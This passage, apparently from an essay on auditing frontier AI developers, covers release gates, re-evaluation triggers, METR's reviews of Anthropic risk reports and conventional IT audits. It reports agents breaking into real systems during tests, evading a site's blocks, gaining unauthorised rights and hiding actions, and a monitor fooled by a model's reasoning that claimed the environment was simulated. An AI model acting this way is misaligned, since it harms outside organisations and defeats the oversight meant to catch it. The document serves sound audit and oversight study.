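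McFadyen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task only after two independent successes, to exclude flukes. An alert should require only one success, since an attacker has to succeed only once.

Staff use of the model is a good source of alerts because the developer's staff may work on long projects with fewer safeguards. METR took some reassurance from OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use, which had found incidents of misbehaviour. But a lack of alerts from staff use would be weak evidence for claim 5 unless some staff had seriously attempted the task.

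Finally, records can show when the last evaluation no longer applies, although a full test after every minor update would be wasteful. METR had found that models similar to GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. It extended this conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it judged that the new model involved no risk-critical changes to what it could access, its architecture or its training incentives. METR still measured the new model's time horizon.

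### A re-evaluation rule for claim 5

In the example, the baseline is a full test of the full-precision weights, with the safeguards off, every tool the service offers and the best of several harnesses. The evaluators run 3,000 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each, and the model never gets past step 4. A quick test uses 300 attempts, which would cost about $3,000 at AISI's average price, plus the specialists' time.

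| Trigger | Record that reveals it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model reaches step 7 in any session or test, and a specialist reproduces it | Reviewers' reports, evaluation logs, reports from outside researchers | Withdraw claim 5 |
| The model reaches step 5 or 6 | The same | Quick test within 5 working days; full test within 20 |
| New weights, including any further training | Model hashes in the deployment log | Full test before the public gets the new weights |
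| A new tool or wider permissions | Signed list of tools | Full test with the tool before the public gets it |
| The service allows more tokens per task than the last test did, or the price per token halves | Settings file, price list | Full test with at least double the earlier budget |
| A new harness raises a similar model's score by 10 points on a public benchmark for agents | Monthly search of leaderboards and papers | Quick test with that harness within 5 working days |
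| Six months pass without a full test | Date of the last test | Suspend claim 5 until the next one |

The price of tokens is on the list because an attacker can buy twice as many with the same money when the price halves. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on cyber tasks. It also found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones, so the developer shouldn't reuse last year's budget for this year's model.

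The developer has to test each model the service uses. If a newer model fails, the developer can't assume that an older one would too, since AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. The developer doesn't have to retest when the wording of the system prompt changes, because a user with the safeguards off could write any prompt. The 10-point limit is a judgement, and the developer and auditor should agree on it before release.

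A well-funded group could build a better harness in private, and it would not appear in the deployment log or on a leaderboard. The rule therefore withdraws claim 5 at step 7 instead of step 10. The three remaining steps are the margin that Goemans and colleagues recommend. If the evaluators find that a better harness typically gets the model four steps further, the developer should move the limit to step 6.

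## Checking a deployment decision against the record

Claim 6 in the hypothetical safety case is that the developer followed its release gate. The indicator for this claim is the share of gate conditions with evidence dated before release. Software can calculate that share, but the share doesn't show who made the release decision, what that person knew or whether anyone objected. To find out, the auditor has to reconstruct the decision.

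Gomez and colleagues classify release gates, escalation and override controls as governance-level controls. Auditors can check these with established methods and few specialised tools, so the work costs less than testing a model. Even so, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in late 2025 that assurance covered developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

### A release, day by day

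Suppose version 4 of the developer's release policy sets four conditions. Evaluators must finish the 3,000-attempt test for claim 5 with no successful attempts. The classifier must miss at most 2% of planted harmful requests. The evaluators must sign a manifest of the configuration they tested. The head of safety, or someone she has authorised in writing, must approve the release after reading the final results.

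| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Version 4 of the policy takes effect | Policy archive |
| 6 April | Evaluators start the test for claim 5, using the simpler harnesses first | Evaluation log |
| 7 April | The head of safety goes on leave and authorises her deputy to approve releases | Signed letter |
| 9 April, 16:00 | The deputy approves the release, with 1,900 of the 3,000 attempts finished | Approval system, evaluation log |
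| 9 April, 17:20 | An evaluator objects that no attempt has yet used the strongest harness | Staff chat |
| 11 April | The test finishes, and the model has never got past step 4 of the attack | Evaluation log |
| 13 April | Version 4.1 takes effect and allows approval once a test is "substantially complete" | Policy archive |
| 13 April | The product team schedules a change to the classifier's threshold | Ticket system |
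| 14 April | The public gets the model, with the threshold at 0.5 | Deployment log |
| 16 April | The product team raises the threshold to 0.6, so the classifier blocks less | Settings history |
| 20 April | In the weekly test, 12 of 300 planted requests get through | Test log |
| 21 April | The developer restores the threshold to 0.5 | Settings history |

The indicator for claim 6 is 100% because the test results, the manifest and the approval are all dated before 14 April. The indicator does not reflect that the deputy approved the release two days before the test ended.

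### Which policy applied

The auditor first establishes which version of the policy was in force when the deputy approved the release. It was version 4, which required a finished test. Version 4.1 took effect before the release, but the deputy had given approval four days earlier and couldn't have relied on it. The auditor should also ask who proposed the new wording and whether they had seen the unfinished results, because claim 6 is valid only if nobody loosened the conditions after seeing results.

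Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 caused a dispute of this kind. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had promised in 2023 to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time a model reached the third. Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the third level, and the policy in force, updated on 14 May, didn't contain everything the company had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy defined the capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered detailed "warning sign evaluations". An auditor would judge the release by the version in force, and report separately that the company had dropped an earlier promise.

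Sometimes even the date isn't precise enough. A forum user, joanv, noticed that Anthropic first gave staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, the same day it updated its policy. This may be a coincidence, but an auditor would need the time of each event to know which version of the policy applied.

A developer may also have more than one policy. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the EU. Its older Preparedness Framework remains in force and is the basis for internal practices that go beyond the law. A release could therefore satisfy the legal framework and still break one of the company's own rules, so the audit report should name the document the auditor checked the release against.

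### What the approver could have known

The auditor next recovers the evidence as it stood at 16:00 on 9 April and ignores everything later. The evaluation log records 1,900 attempts and no successes. By the rule of three, the model's success rate could still have been as high as about 0.16%, which would give an attacker with 50 attempts a 7.6% chance of at least one success. Completing all 3,000 attempts without a success would have lowered that chance to about 5%. The 1,100 missing attempts mattered more than their number suggests, because they were the ones with the strongest harness, and without them the developer had no evidence on 9 April of what the model could do with it.

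The log shows what evidence existed, but the deputy may have seen less. Suppose he received a one-page summary that reported "no successful attacks" and left out the number of attempts. The auditor would find this by reading the documents sent to the deputy, but would have to interview him to learn whether he knew the test was still running. Checking the documents is easier if the developer's approval system stores a hash of every file the approver received. A hash can't prove that the approver read the file, but the auditor can use it to detect whether someone later substituted a better one.

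Original files matter because safety arguments tend to improve under review. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic revised the report in March, partly in response to METR's comments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that the revision let METR drop two significant objections and six minor ones. METR published reviews of both versions and recommends the first review, which assesses the original report. An auditor who saw only the March version would give Anthropic credit for reasoning that it added after February.

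### Conditions, authority and dissent

The auditor can now check each condition twice, at approval and at release.

| Condition in version 4 | At approval, 9 April | At release, 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| Test for claim 5 finished without a success | Not met: 1,900 of 3,000 attempts | Met |
| Classifier misses at most 2% | Met: 2 of 400 planted requests on 2 April | Met: same classifier and settings |
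| Signed manifest of the tested configuration | Met | Met: matches the machines in service |
| Authorised person approves after reading the final results | Not met: no final results existed | Not met: nobody renewed the approval |

Software could fill in most of this table. It should compare each piece of evidence with the time of approval as well as the time of release, which would have exposed the problem on 9 April.

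An automated check would probably wrongly report a breach, because the policy names the head of safety and the approval came from her deputy's account. The letter of 7 April shows that the deputy had permission. The check could also miss a real breach if an assistant used the head of safety's account to approve a release without her knowledge.

The auditor should find out who approved the release and who could have stopped it or demanded a closer look. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but hadn't. That doesn't break any rule, but the Trust's power to request a review adds little assurance if it isn't used.

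Next, the auditor looks for exceptions and dissent. A policy may allow someone to waive a condition, in which case there should be a record of who did so and why. The example contains no such record. The evaluator's message of 17:20 identified the main gap in the evidence five days before release, so the auditor would need to know whether the deputy read it and whether anyone replied. Staff often raise such objections in meetings or private conversations, so the auditor should also interview the people who ran the tests, without their managers present.

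Summaries can also omit dissent. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of its entry-level researchers, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of them had first given answers that implied a higher risk, including two who thought the model could already do the job with modest extra tooling. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or changed their minds. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report on this point.

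METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it received only summaries of the conversations. Following up only with people who gave inconvenient answers can bias a survey even if no one applies pressure. The auditor should therefore ask for the original answers with their dates. A developer that wants to check for misunderstandings should also question some of the people who gave the convenient answer.

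### Evidence that arrives later

The last step is to check whether later evidence should have reopened the decision. On 11 April the finished test supported the release, so the deputy could have met the condition by reading the results and renewing his approval, without delaying the release past 14 April.

The deputy approved a service with the threshold at 0.5, so the higher miss rate after it was raised to 0.6 on 16 April doesn't show that his approval was wrong. But the ticket shows that, a day before release, the product team had already scheduled the change. Anyone who knew about it should have told the deputy that the approved configuration would last only two days, so the auditor would have to ask who knew.

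The change also broke Claim 3, which requires a new test after any change to the classifier, because nobody ran one until the weekly test on 20 April. If the true miss rate were still 2%, 12 or more misses in 300 would happen only about 2% of the time. By the time the developer restored the old setting, the service had handled about 1.6 million sessions with a weaker classifier. Someone should review the sessions from those five days that scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

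The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. This led the company to change its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons to a worse one. Its earlier reports had accurately described what it believed, but that belief was wrong. Every release decision that relied on those classifiers during the eleven months would need to be rechecked.

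### Three separate verdicts

An auditor can judge separately whether the developer followed its process, whether the evidence supported the release decision at the time, and whether the decision was right. Combining these judgments into a single pass or fail would hide the most useful findings.

| Verdict | What machine records can settle | What needs documents, interviews or judgement | Result in the example |
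|---|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its process | The order of events, whether tests finished, which account approved | Which policy applied, whether the approver had authority, whether anyone granted an exception | No |
| The evidence supported the decision | Which results existed at the time and for which configuration | Whether the tests were hard enough, what the approver understood, how much risk is acceptable | Not on 9 April; yes for claim 5 by 11 April |
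| The decision was right | Later incidents and test results | What went unnoticed, what a delay would have cost, whether the benefits justified the risk | Probably, for the configuration the deputy approved |

Machine records come closest to settling the first verdict, though the letter of 7 April shows that they can be misleading. For the second verdict, they provide the facts but not the standard for judging them. If the policy had required only 100 attempts, the developer could easily have followed it and received a favorable first verdict with evidence far too weak to support the release.

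The third verdict is the hardest because outcomes depend partly on luck. If each of a developer's releases has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about nine in ten will cause none. A month without incident after a release is therefore poor evidence that the decision was good. A bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was bad either, if the approver had strong evidence and the risk was small.

METR's review of the February 2026 report shows why the second and third verdicts should stay separate. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed but considered the report's evidence inadequate. On the crucial question in the staff survey, the most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 49% chance. Staff also learned at the outset that the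 survey was one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".

If METR had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own evaluations and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is more convincing here than it would be for claim 5, because many people want to automate research and would have reason to announce a success. But Anthropic couldn't have had months of public use as evidence when it released the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the view that the risk was low, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic had good grounds for thinking so at the time.

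### What METR saw and what it took on trust

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of this kind, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The work began on 20 August 2025, about three months after the release of Opus 4, and METR published the review in late October. Its staff read the full report, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold.

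For much of the rest, METR depended on answers from Anthropic. It sent the company an assurance checklist of assumptions to confirm or reject. One was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous capability. Another was that training had not penalised the model for writing down reasoning about deception, which could teach it to hide such reasoning. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

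METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed one, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also reported Anthropic's statement that the company had received no relevant whistleblowing complaints.

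Anthropic first indicated on the checklist that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but METR followed up on only a few areas in this way, so the remaining answers could contain similar mistakes.

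METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from both models was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims without stating them in its reasoning, in which case Anthropic's tests could miss them. It considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities.

The 2026 review of Opus 4.6 similarly concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, though with stronger reservations about the evidence. METR thought the model might recognise Anthropic's alignment tests as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR put more than two dozen questions to Anthropic, and some of the answers settled its objections. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its scan of training tasks for any that reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then made a basic check of those by hand. METR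 also urged Anthropic to raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% to nearly 100%. If the 10% is a random sample of sessions, a single bad session has a 90% chance of going unmonitored.

The two sabotage reviews assess Anthropic's argument and its conclusion, so they are relevant to the second and third verdicts. They don't establish who approved a release or what that person had read, so they provide almost no evidence about claim 6.

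Later work in 2026 varied widely in depth. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as with METR's earlier reviews that year, but it made no redactions.

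The November review drew on much more evidence. Over about 11 weeks, METR analysed internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

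That finding should prompt Anthropic to re-examine its July assessment, even though the overall risk rating may stand. The auditor would again have to start by checking the policy version, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a change to the threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. The same model could exceed the threshold under one wording but not the other.

The public can check less of METR's November work than of its earlier reviews because Anthropic redacted a lot, including some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help competitors and show others how to go faster. That is a serious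 reason, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR where they could previously follow much of its reasoning. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

### Decisions to keep training and decisions not to release

An auditor might also reconstruct decisions other than a release, such as whether to continue training. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Such a rule would move the safety check to the period when agents can already cause harm during tests, but it would complicate the second step of the procedure. The weights change throughout training, so every test result describes a model that the developer is about to replace. In the example, the test for claim 5 took five days. If the developer reviewed a training run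 every ten days without pausing it, the run would be halfway to the next review when the results from the last one arrived. The auditor would need to know which saved copy of the model each result describes, and why the developer thought the result would still hold for the next stretch of training.

A decision not to release a model gives outsiders even less to examine. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

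Outsiders can check whether the model appears among OpenAI's public products. They can't use it, so they can't repeat the tests or compare it with the previous model. The news report also doesn't establish how often the model exceeded its limits, what rate OpenAI would have accepted, or who made the decision. Safety may have been the only reason for the decision, or cost and commercial timing may have contributed.

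An auditor with inside access could settle some of this by the same procedure. They would check whether the failed tests predate the decision and whether the policy in force at the time contained a condition that the model failed. They could also check the deployment log to see whether OpenAI's staff continued to use the model, since a model withheld from the public can still do damage inside the company.

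The auditor still could not reach the third verdict, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model. The auditor should also compare the shelved model with those that OpenAI did release. If OpenAI had released an earlier model that failed the same test by a similar margin, the decision to shelve this one would be weak evidence of how the company normally applies its gate.

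## How this compares with access-control and logging audits

Banks and hospitals also keep approvals, settings histories and deployment logs, and auditors were checking them long before AI safety cases existed. An access-control audit checks who can reach which systems and whether that access matches policy. A logging audit checks that the company records the required events, keeps and protects the records, and reviews them. Auditors usually do both, because they need logs to see what people did with the access shown in the account lists.

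### A conventional audit of the example developer

Suppose an auditor wants to know who could have weakened the classifier in the hypothetical case over the past year, and whether anyone would have noticed. The numbers are again invented.

1. The auditor takes the list of accounts that can change the classifier's settings directly from the system and compares it with job roles. Of 60 accounts, 41 belong to people who need the access, 6 to people who have moved to other teams and 2 to people who have left. The other 11 are automated accounts, 3 of which have no named owner.
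2. The auditor samples 25 of the year's 180 access approvals. In each case, someone other than the requester should have given approval before the access began, and the rights granted should match those requested.
3. For removals, the auditor draws 25 names from the payroll department's list of leavers and checks when each person's access ended. A sample from the IT department's list of closed accounts would miss anyone IT forgot.
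4. Administrators get closer attention. The auditor checks whether they share passwords, whether their extra rights expire, and whether one person can both change the threshold and delete the record of the change. An engineer without these rights then attempts a change, which the system should refuse.
5. To test the log's coverage, someone carries out each type of event that the policy requires the log to contain, and the auditor looks for the entries. To test retention, the auditor requests an entry from eleven months ago. To test review, the auditor picks past alerts and finds out what staff did about each one.

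Review can fail even when logging works. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives. Those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

Samples of this size also leave a lot of doubt. If 18 of the 180 approvals were improper, a sample of 25 would have about a 6% chance of containing none of them. A script could check all 180 if the approvals were in a fixed format, but only a person who knows what the team does could judge whether somebody's job requires the access.

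### Design, operation and SOC 2

Auditors test whether a control is designed effectively and whether it operates effectively. The design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when people follow it. The control operates effectively if people followed it, and it worked, throughout the audit period. Suppose a second person has to approve every change to the threshold. The design is weak if engineers can choose a close colleague who approves everything, even if every change has an approval. If the design is sound but engineers sometimes skip approval by editing the settings file directly, the control does not operate effectively.

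Gomez and colleagues explain that procedures and system documents can show whether a control is well designed, but auditors need interviews, walkthroughs and incident records to find out whether it works in practice. They cite audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's controls, follows the same division. An independent accounting firm assesses the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria always include security and can include availability, confidentiality, privacy and accurate processing. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions. Gomez and colleagues note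 that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclose security certifications such as SOC 2 on their websites.

In the release example from the previous section, the product team weakened the classifier for five days in April by raising its threshold. A Type 1 report dated 30 June would show the correct threshold. A Type 2 report for January to June might include the change in its sample. If staff made 40 changes in that time and the auditor sampled 10 at random, there would be a 25% chance of including it. The auditor would then check whether the right person had approved the change. If so, the change would pass even though the classifier missed more harmful requests in those five days, because the control only requires that the right person approve each change.

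A SOC 2 report covers only the system that the company describes in it. The company can leave out a supplier's controls if it discloses the omission, so a reader should check whether the report covers the places where outside partners test the models.

### Three layers of audit

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of a frontier developer into three layers and compare how quickly findings become outdated, what the audits cost and how much they interfere with releases.

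| Layer | What the auditor examines | How fast findings age | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, reliability of classifiers | Fast, because models and attack methods keep changing | High: scarce specialists and repeated tests | High: a test can hold up a release |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response | At a medium rate, because these controls change more slowly than models | Medium: ordinary IT audit skills mostly transfer | Medium: affects important infrastructure, usually outside the main release process |
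| Governance | Who makes decisions, who oversees them, how staff escalate concerns | Slowly, because decision rights seldom change | Low: mostly interviews and documents | Low: extra procedures and reporting |
| All three together | The links between the layers | Slowly, because one layer can reveal or offset a weakness in another | High, though some evidence serves several audits | Medium: the company can stagger the work |

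These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The last row is the most doubtful, since an outdated test of a model's capabilities stays outdated even if the auditor also examines the board. Developers already bear part of the high cost of model-level audits, because many of them include outside evaluations in their release process.

Access-control and logging audits belong to the system layer, along with claims 1, 2 and 4 in the hypothetical case. Claims 3 and 5 belong to the model layer and claim 6 to the governance layer.

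Gomez and colleagues conclude that system-level audits can establish whether a company would detect and contain a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. These audits therefore can't measure the risk that the controls have to contain, or show whether deploying the model was appropriate. Suppose two services have identical controls, and 50 serious requests for help with an attack get past them each month. One service's model succeeds at one request in 1,000, which produces an attack about every 20 months. The other's succeeds at one in five, which produces 10 attacks a month. Access-control and logging audits could give identical results for both services.

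Governance audits have a similar weakness. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies could have formed a good opinion of the company.

Gomez and colleagues recommend continuous auditing mainly for system-level controls and some technical signals close to the model. Conventional auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year and low-risk ones every two to three years. More frequent audits are rare because each one takes weeks and requires staff to answer questions and find documents. An automated feed of evidence avoids most of those requests, but it is the least mature of the options that Gomez and colleagues compare.

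### More checks on the same controls

The hourly check for claim 2 compares two lists and looks for gaps. Auditors have long done this with invoices and deliveries, but usually once a year and on a sample, whereas the script runs every hour and covers every listed session. A conventional auditor might read 25 of the developer's closed misuse cases, while a script can check the timestamps on all 14,900 cases flagged in a month.

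Both frequency and coverage matter. If failures are equally likely at any time of year, an annual audit finds a failure six months after it begins, on average, while an hourly check finds it after about half an hour, plus the time to produce the report. A sample would almost certainly have missed the three unscreened sessions on 12 May. A complete series can also show a pattern, such as a gap in screening every time the classifier restarts.

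The hourly check shows only whether the classifier ran. Even running it every second would provide no evidence about the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Planted requests provide that evidence because they test the classifier experimentally. A single test by a specialist would be just as informative, but repeating it weekly keeps the result current.

The tables below compare a good conventional audit with the continuous audit for each claim in the hypothetical case. In the second table, the entry before each semicolon is for the conventional audit and the entry after it is for the continuous one.

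| Claim | Conventional audit: question and coverage | Continuous audit: question and coverage | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The assessed model is in service | Did an authorised person approve each deployment? A sample of deployments | Does each machine report an approved hash? Every listed machine | Conventional: the wrong model, properly approved. Continuous: a machine that reports a false hash |
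| 2. The classifier runs on all external traffic | Do the gateway's settings require a score? The settings and some test sessions | Does each session have a score? Every listed session | Both: a route that nobody listed |
| 3. The classifier misses few harmful requests | Who changed the classifier, and with what approval? A sample of changes | How many planted requests get through? A few hundred a week | Conventional: the miss rate. Continuous: attack methods that nobody planted |
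| 4. Staff review flagged cases in time | Did reviewers follow the procedure? About 25 cases, read in full | Did each case get a decision within 24 hours? Every flagged case | Conventional: lapses outside the sample. Continuous: careless decisions made on time |
| 5. The model cannot complete the attack | Who can use the model without safeguards, and did the developer keep the test records? All such accounts | Has anything changed since the last test? Every change on the agreed list | Both: what the model can do |
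| 6. The developer followed its release gate | Did the right person approve, and on what evidence? One or more releases, with interviews | Do the results and approval predate the release? Every release | Conventional: releases outside the sample. Continuous: what the approver knew |

| Claim | Delay before a failure shows | Skills | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to a year; about an hour | IT audit; software and hardware security | Account lists; machine lists and hashes |
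| 2 | Up to a year; about an hour | IT audit; data engineering | Gateway settings; session numbers |
| 3 | The miss rate never shows; a week or more | IT audit; the ability to write realistic attacks | Change records; weaknesses of the classifier |
| 4 | Up to a year; about a day | IT audit and some knowledge of misuse; data engineering | Users' conversations; timestamps |
| 5 | Neither finds it without a new capability test | IT audit; elicitation, once a change triggers a test | Names of people with access; details of a dangerous capability |
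| 6 | Up to a year; at release | Interviewing and knowledge of policy; data engineering | Internal discussions; dates and file hashes |

For some claims, such as claim 4, the continuous audit exposes fewer secrets than the conventional one. For claim 3 it exposes more, since a list of requests that get past the classifier would help an attacker. Gomez and colleagues generally rate organisation charts and policies as the least sensitive type of evidence, and technical material, such as model weights and logs, as the most sensitive.

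An auditor can avoid most of this exposure by working from documents, but that limits what the audit can establish. METR reviewed the methods OpenAI used to test whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous capabilities. METR worked from documentation alone, so it gave assurance about the methods but could not confirm the test results.

### Why each audit needs the other

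An engineer who administers the logs can falsify the evidence for most of the claims. In the hypothetical case, someone with the right account could exclude a partner's sessions from the matching script, or switch off a collector and edit the server count. Someone with the signing key could sign a report of a check that never ran. FedRAMP warns assessors that automation alone isn't proof.

The auditor therefore needs a conventional access-control audit of the monitoring system before relying on its results. It should cover everyone who can edit the test scripts, change thresholds, sign reports or delete records. Nobody responsible for the classifier's results should have any of these rights. Giving the log's root to an outsider protects only the entries made before then from a dishonest administrator.

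The access-control audit in turn depends on reliable logs. The list of 60 accounts shows that two people who had left could still change the classifier, but only the log can show whether either of them did. If an administrator could have deleted log entries, a log that shows no suspicious changes is weak evidence that nobody made any.

AI agents now hold accounts as well. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, agents gained rights they weren't meant to have or tried to hide what they had done. The account list should include every agent and name a person responsible for each. Agents don't appear on the payroll's list of leavers, so their access should expire when their tasks end. Anthropic has reduced the number of human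 and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Several incidents in 2026 show what these audits can and can't find. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag tests of their cyber abilities. Irregular, an outside partner, had built the test environments. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

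In one incident, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the roughly one hour it was online. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July hadn't noticed the intrusions.

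Anthropic began its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest incident known at the time was from April. In a letter on Representative Casar's website, members of Congress complained that that incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure.

The delay was longer than that. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, dating from January. The July search had covered about 141,000 test runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet, but it had missed a set of transcripts that staff found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and this found the same four incidents and no others that were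 as severe.

The company had recorded and kept the transcripts but hadn't reviewed them well enough. Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the tests, though it monitored some high-risk tests in real time. It hasn't published the sampling rate. The four incidents involved seven runs. A random sample of 10% of runs would have had a 52% chance of including at least one of the seven, and a 1% sample would have had a 7% chance.

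We can only infer whether an audit would have caught the problem. A conventional audit that covered Irregular's test environment would probably have found the open connection, since auditors routinely check that isolated networks are in fact isolated. An audit of Anthropic's own systems would probably have missed it, because the misconfiguration was at the partner. Step 5 of the conventional audit might also have revealed how few transcripts anyone reviewed.

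A continuous check would probably have been much faster. A sealed test environment should make no outside connections, so a single one is enough to raise an alarm. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an hourly check could have stopped many of them partway. It might still have been too slow for the malicious package, because preventing that required a system that blocks the action before it happens. Anthropic says that checking the internet paths before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

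Anthropic later ran its newer monitors on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and the live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the incident with the malicious package, because the monitor accepted the claim in Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated. The model could not edit the log, but it wrote part of the evidence the monitor relied on. Anthropic also knew the details of the incidents when it ran these tests, so the good results may not carry over to new kinds of failure.

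Neither an access-control audit nor a logging audit would have shown how the models would behave with an open connection. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. These findings are about the models, and Anthropic could have obtained them even if every network setting had been correct.

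### The OpenAI agent and the Australian portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and got around the site's attempts to block it. The agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The site holds aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

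OpenAI learned of the access in August, during a wider review of its agents' activity that it had begun partly because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the notice went to a general email inbox. The government's systems hadn't detected the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

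A simple alarm on outside connections would probably not have worked here. OpenAI said that its models were trying to look up answers, so they were presumably meant to use the internet, and such connections would have been normal. A monitor would have had to detect that a site had refused a request and that the agent then got in by another route. That is possible in principle, but the published accounts don't explain how the agent got past the blocks, so outsiders can't say how reliably a monitor would have caught it. A conventional audit of OpenAI might have found that agents could reach outside websites with too few limits, but probably not this breach.

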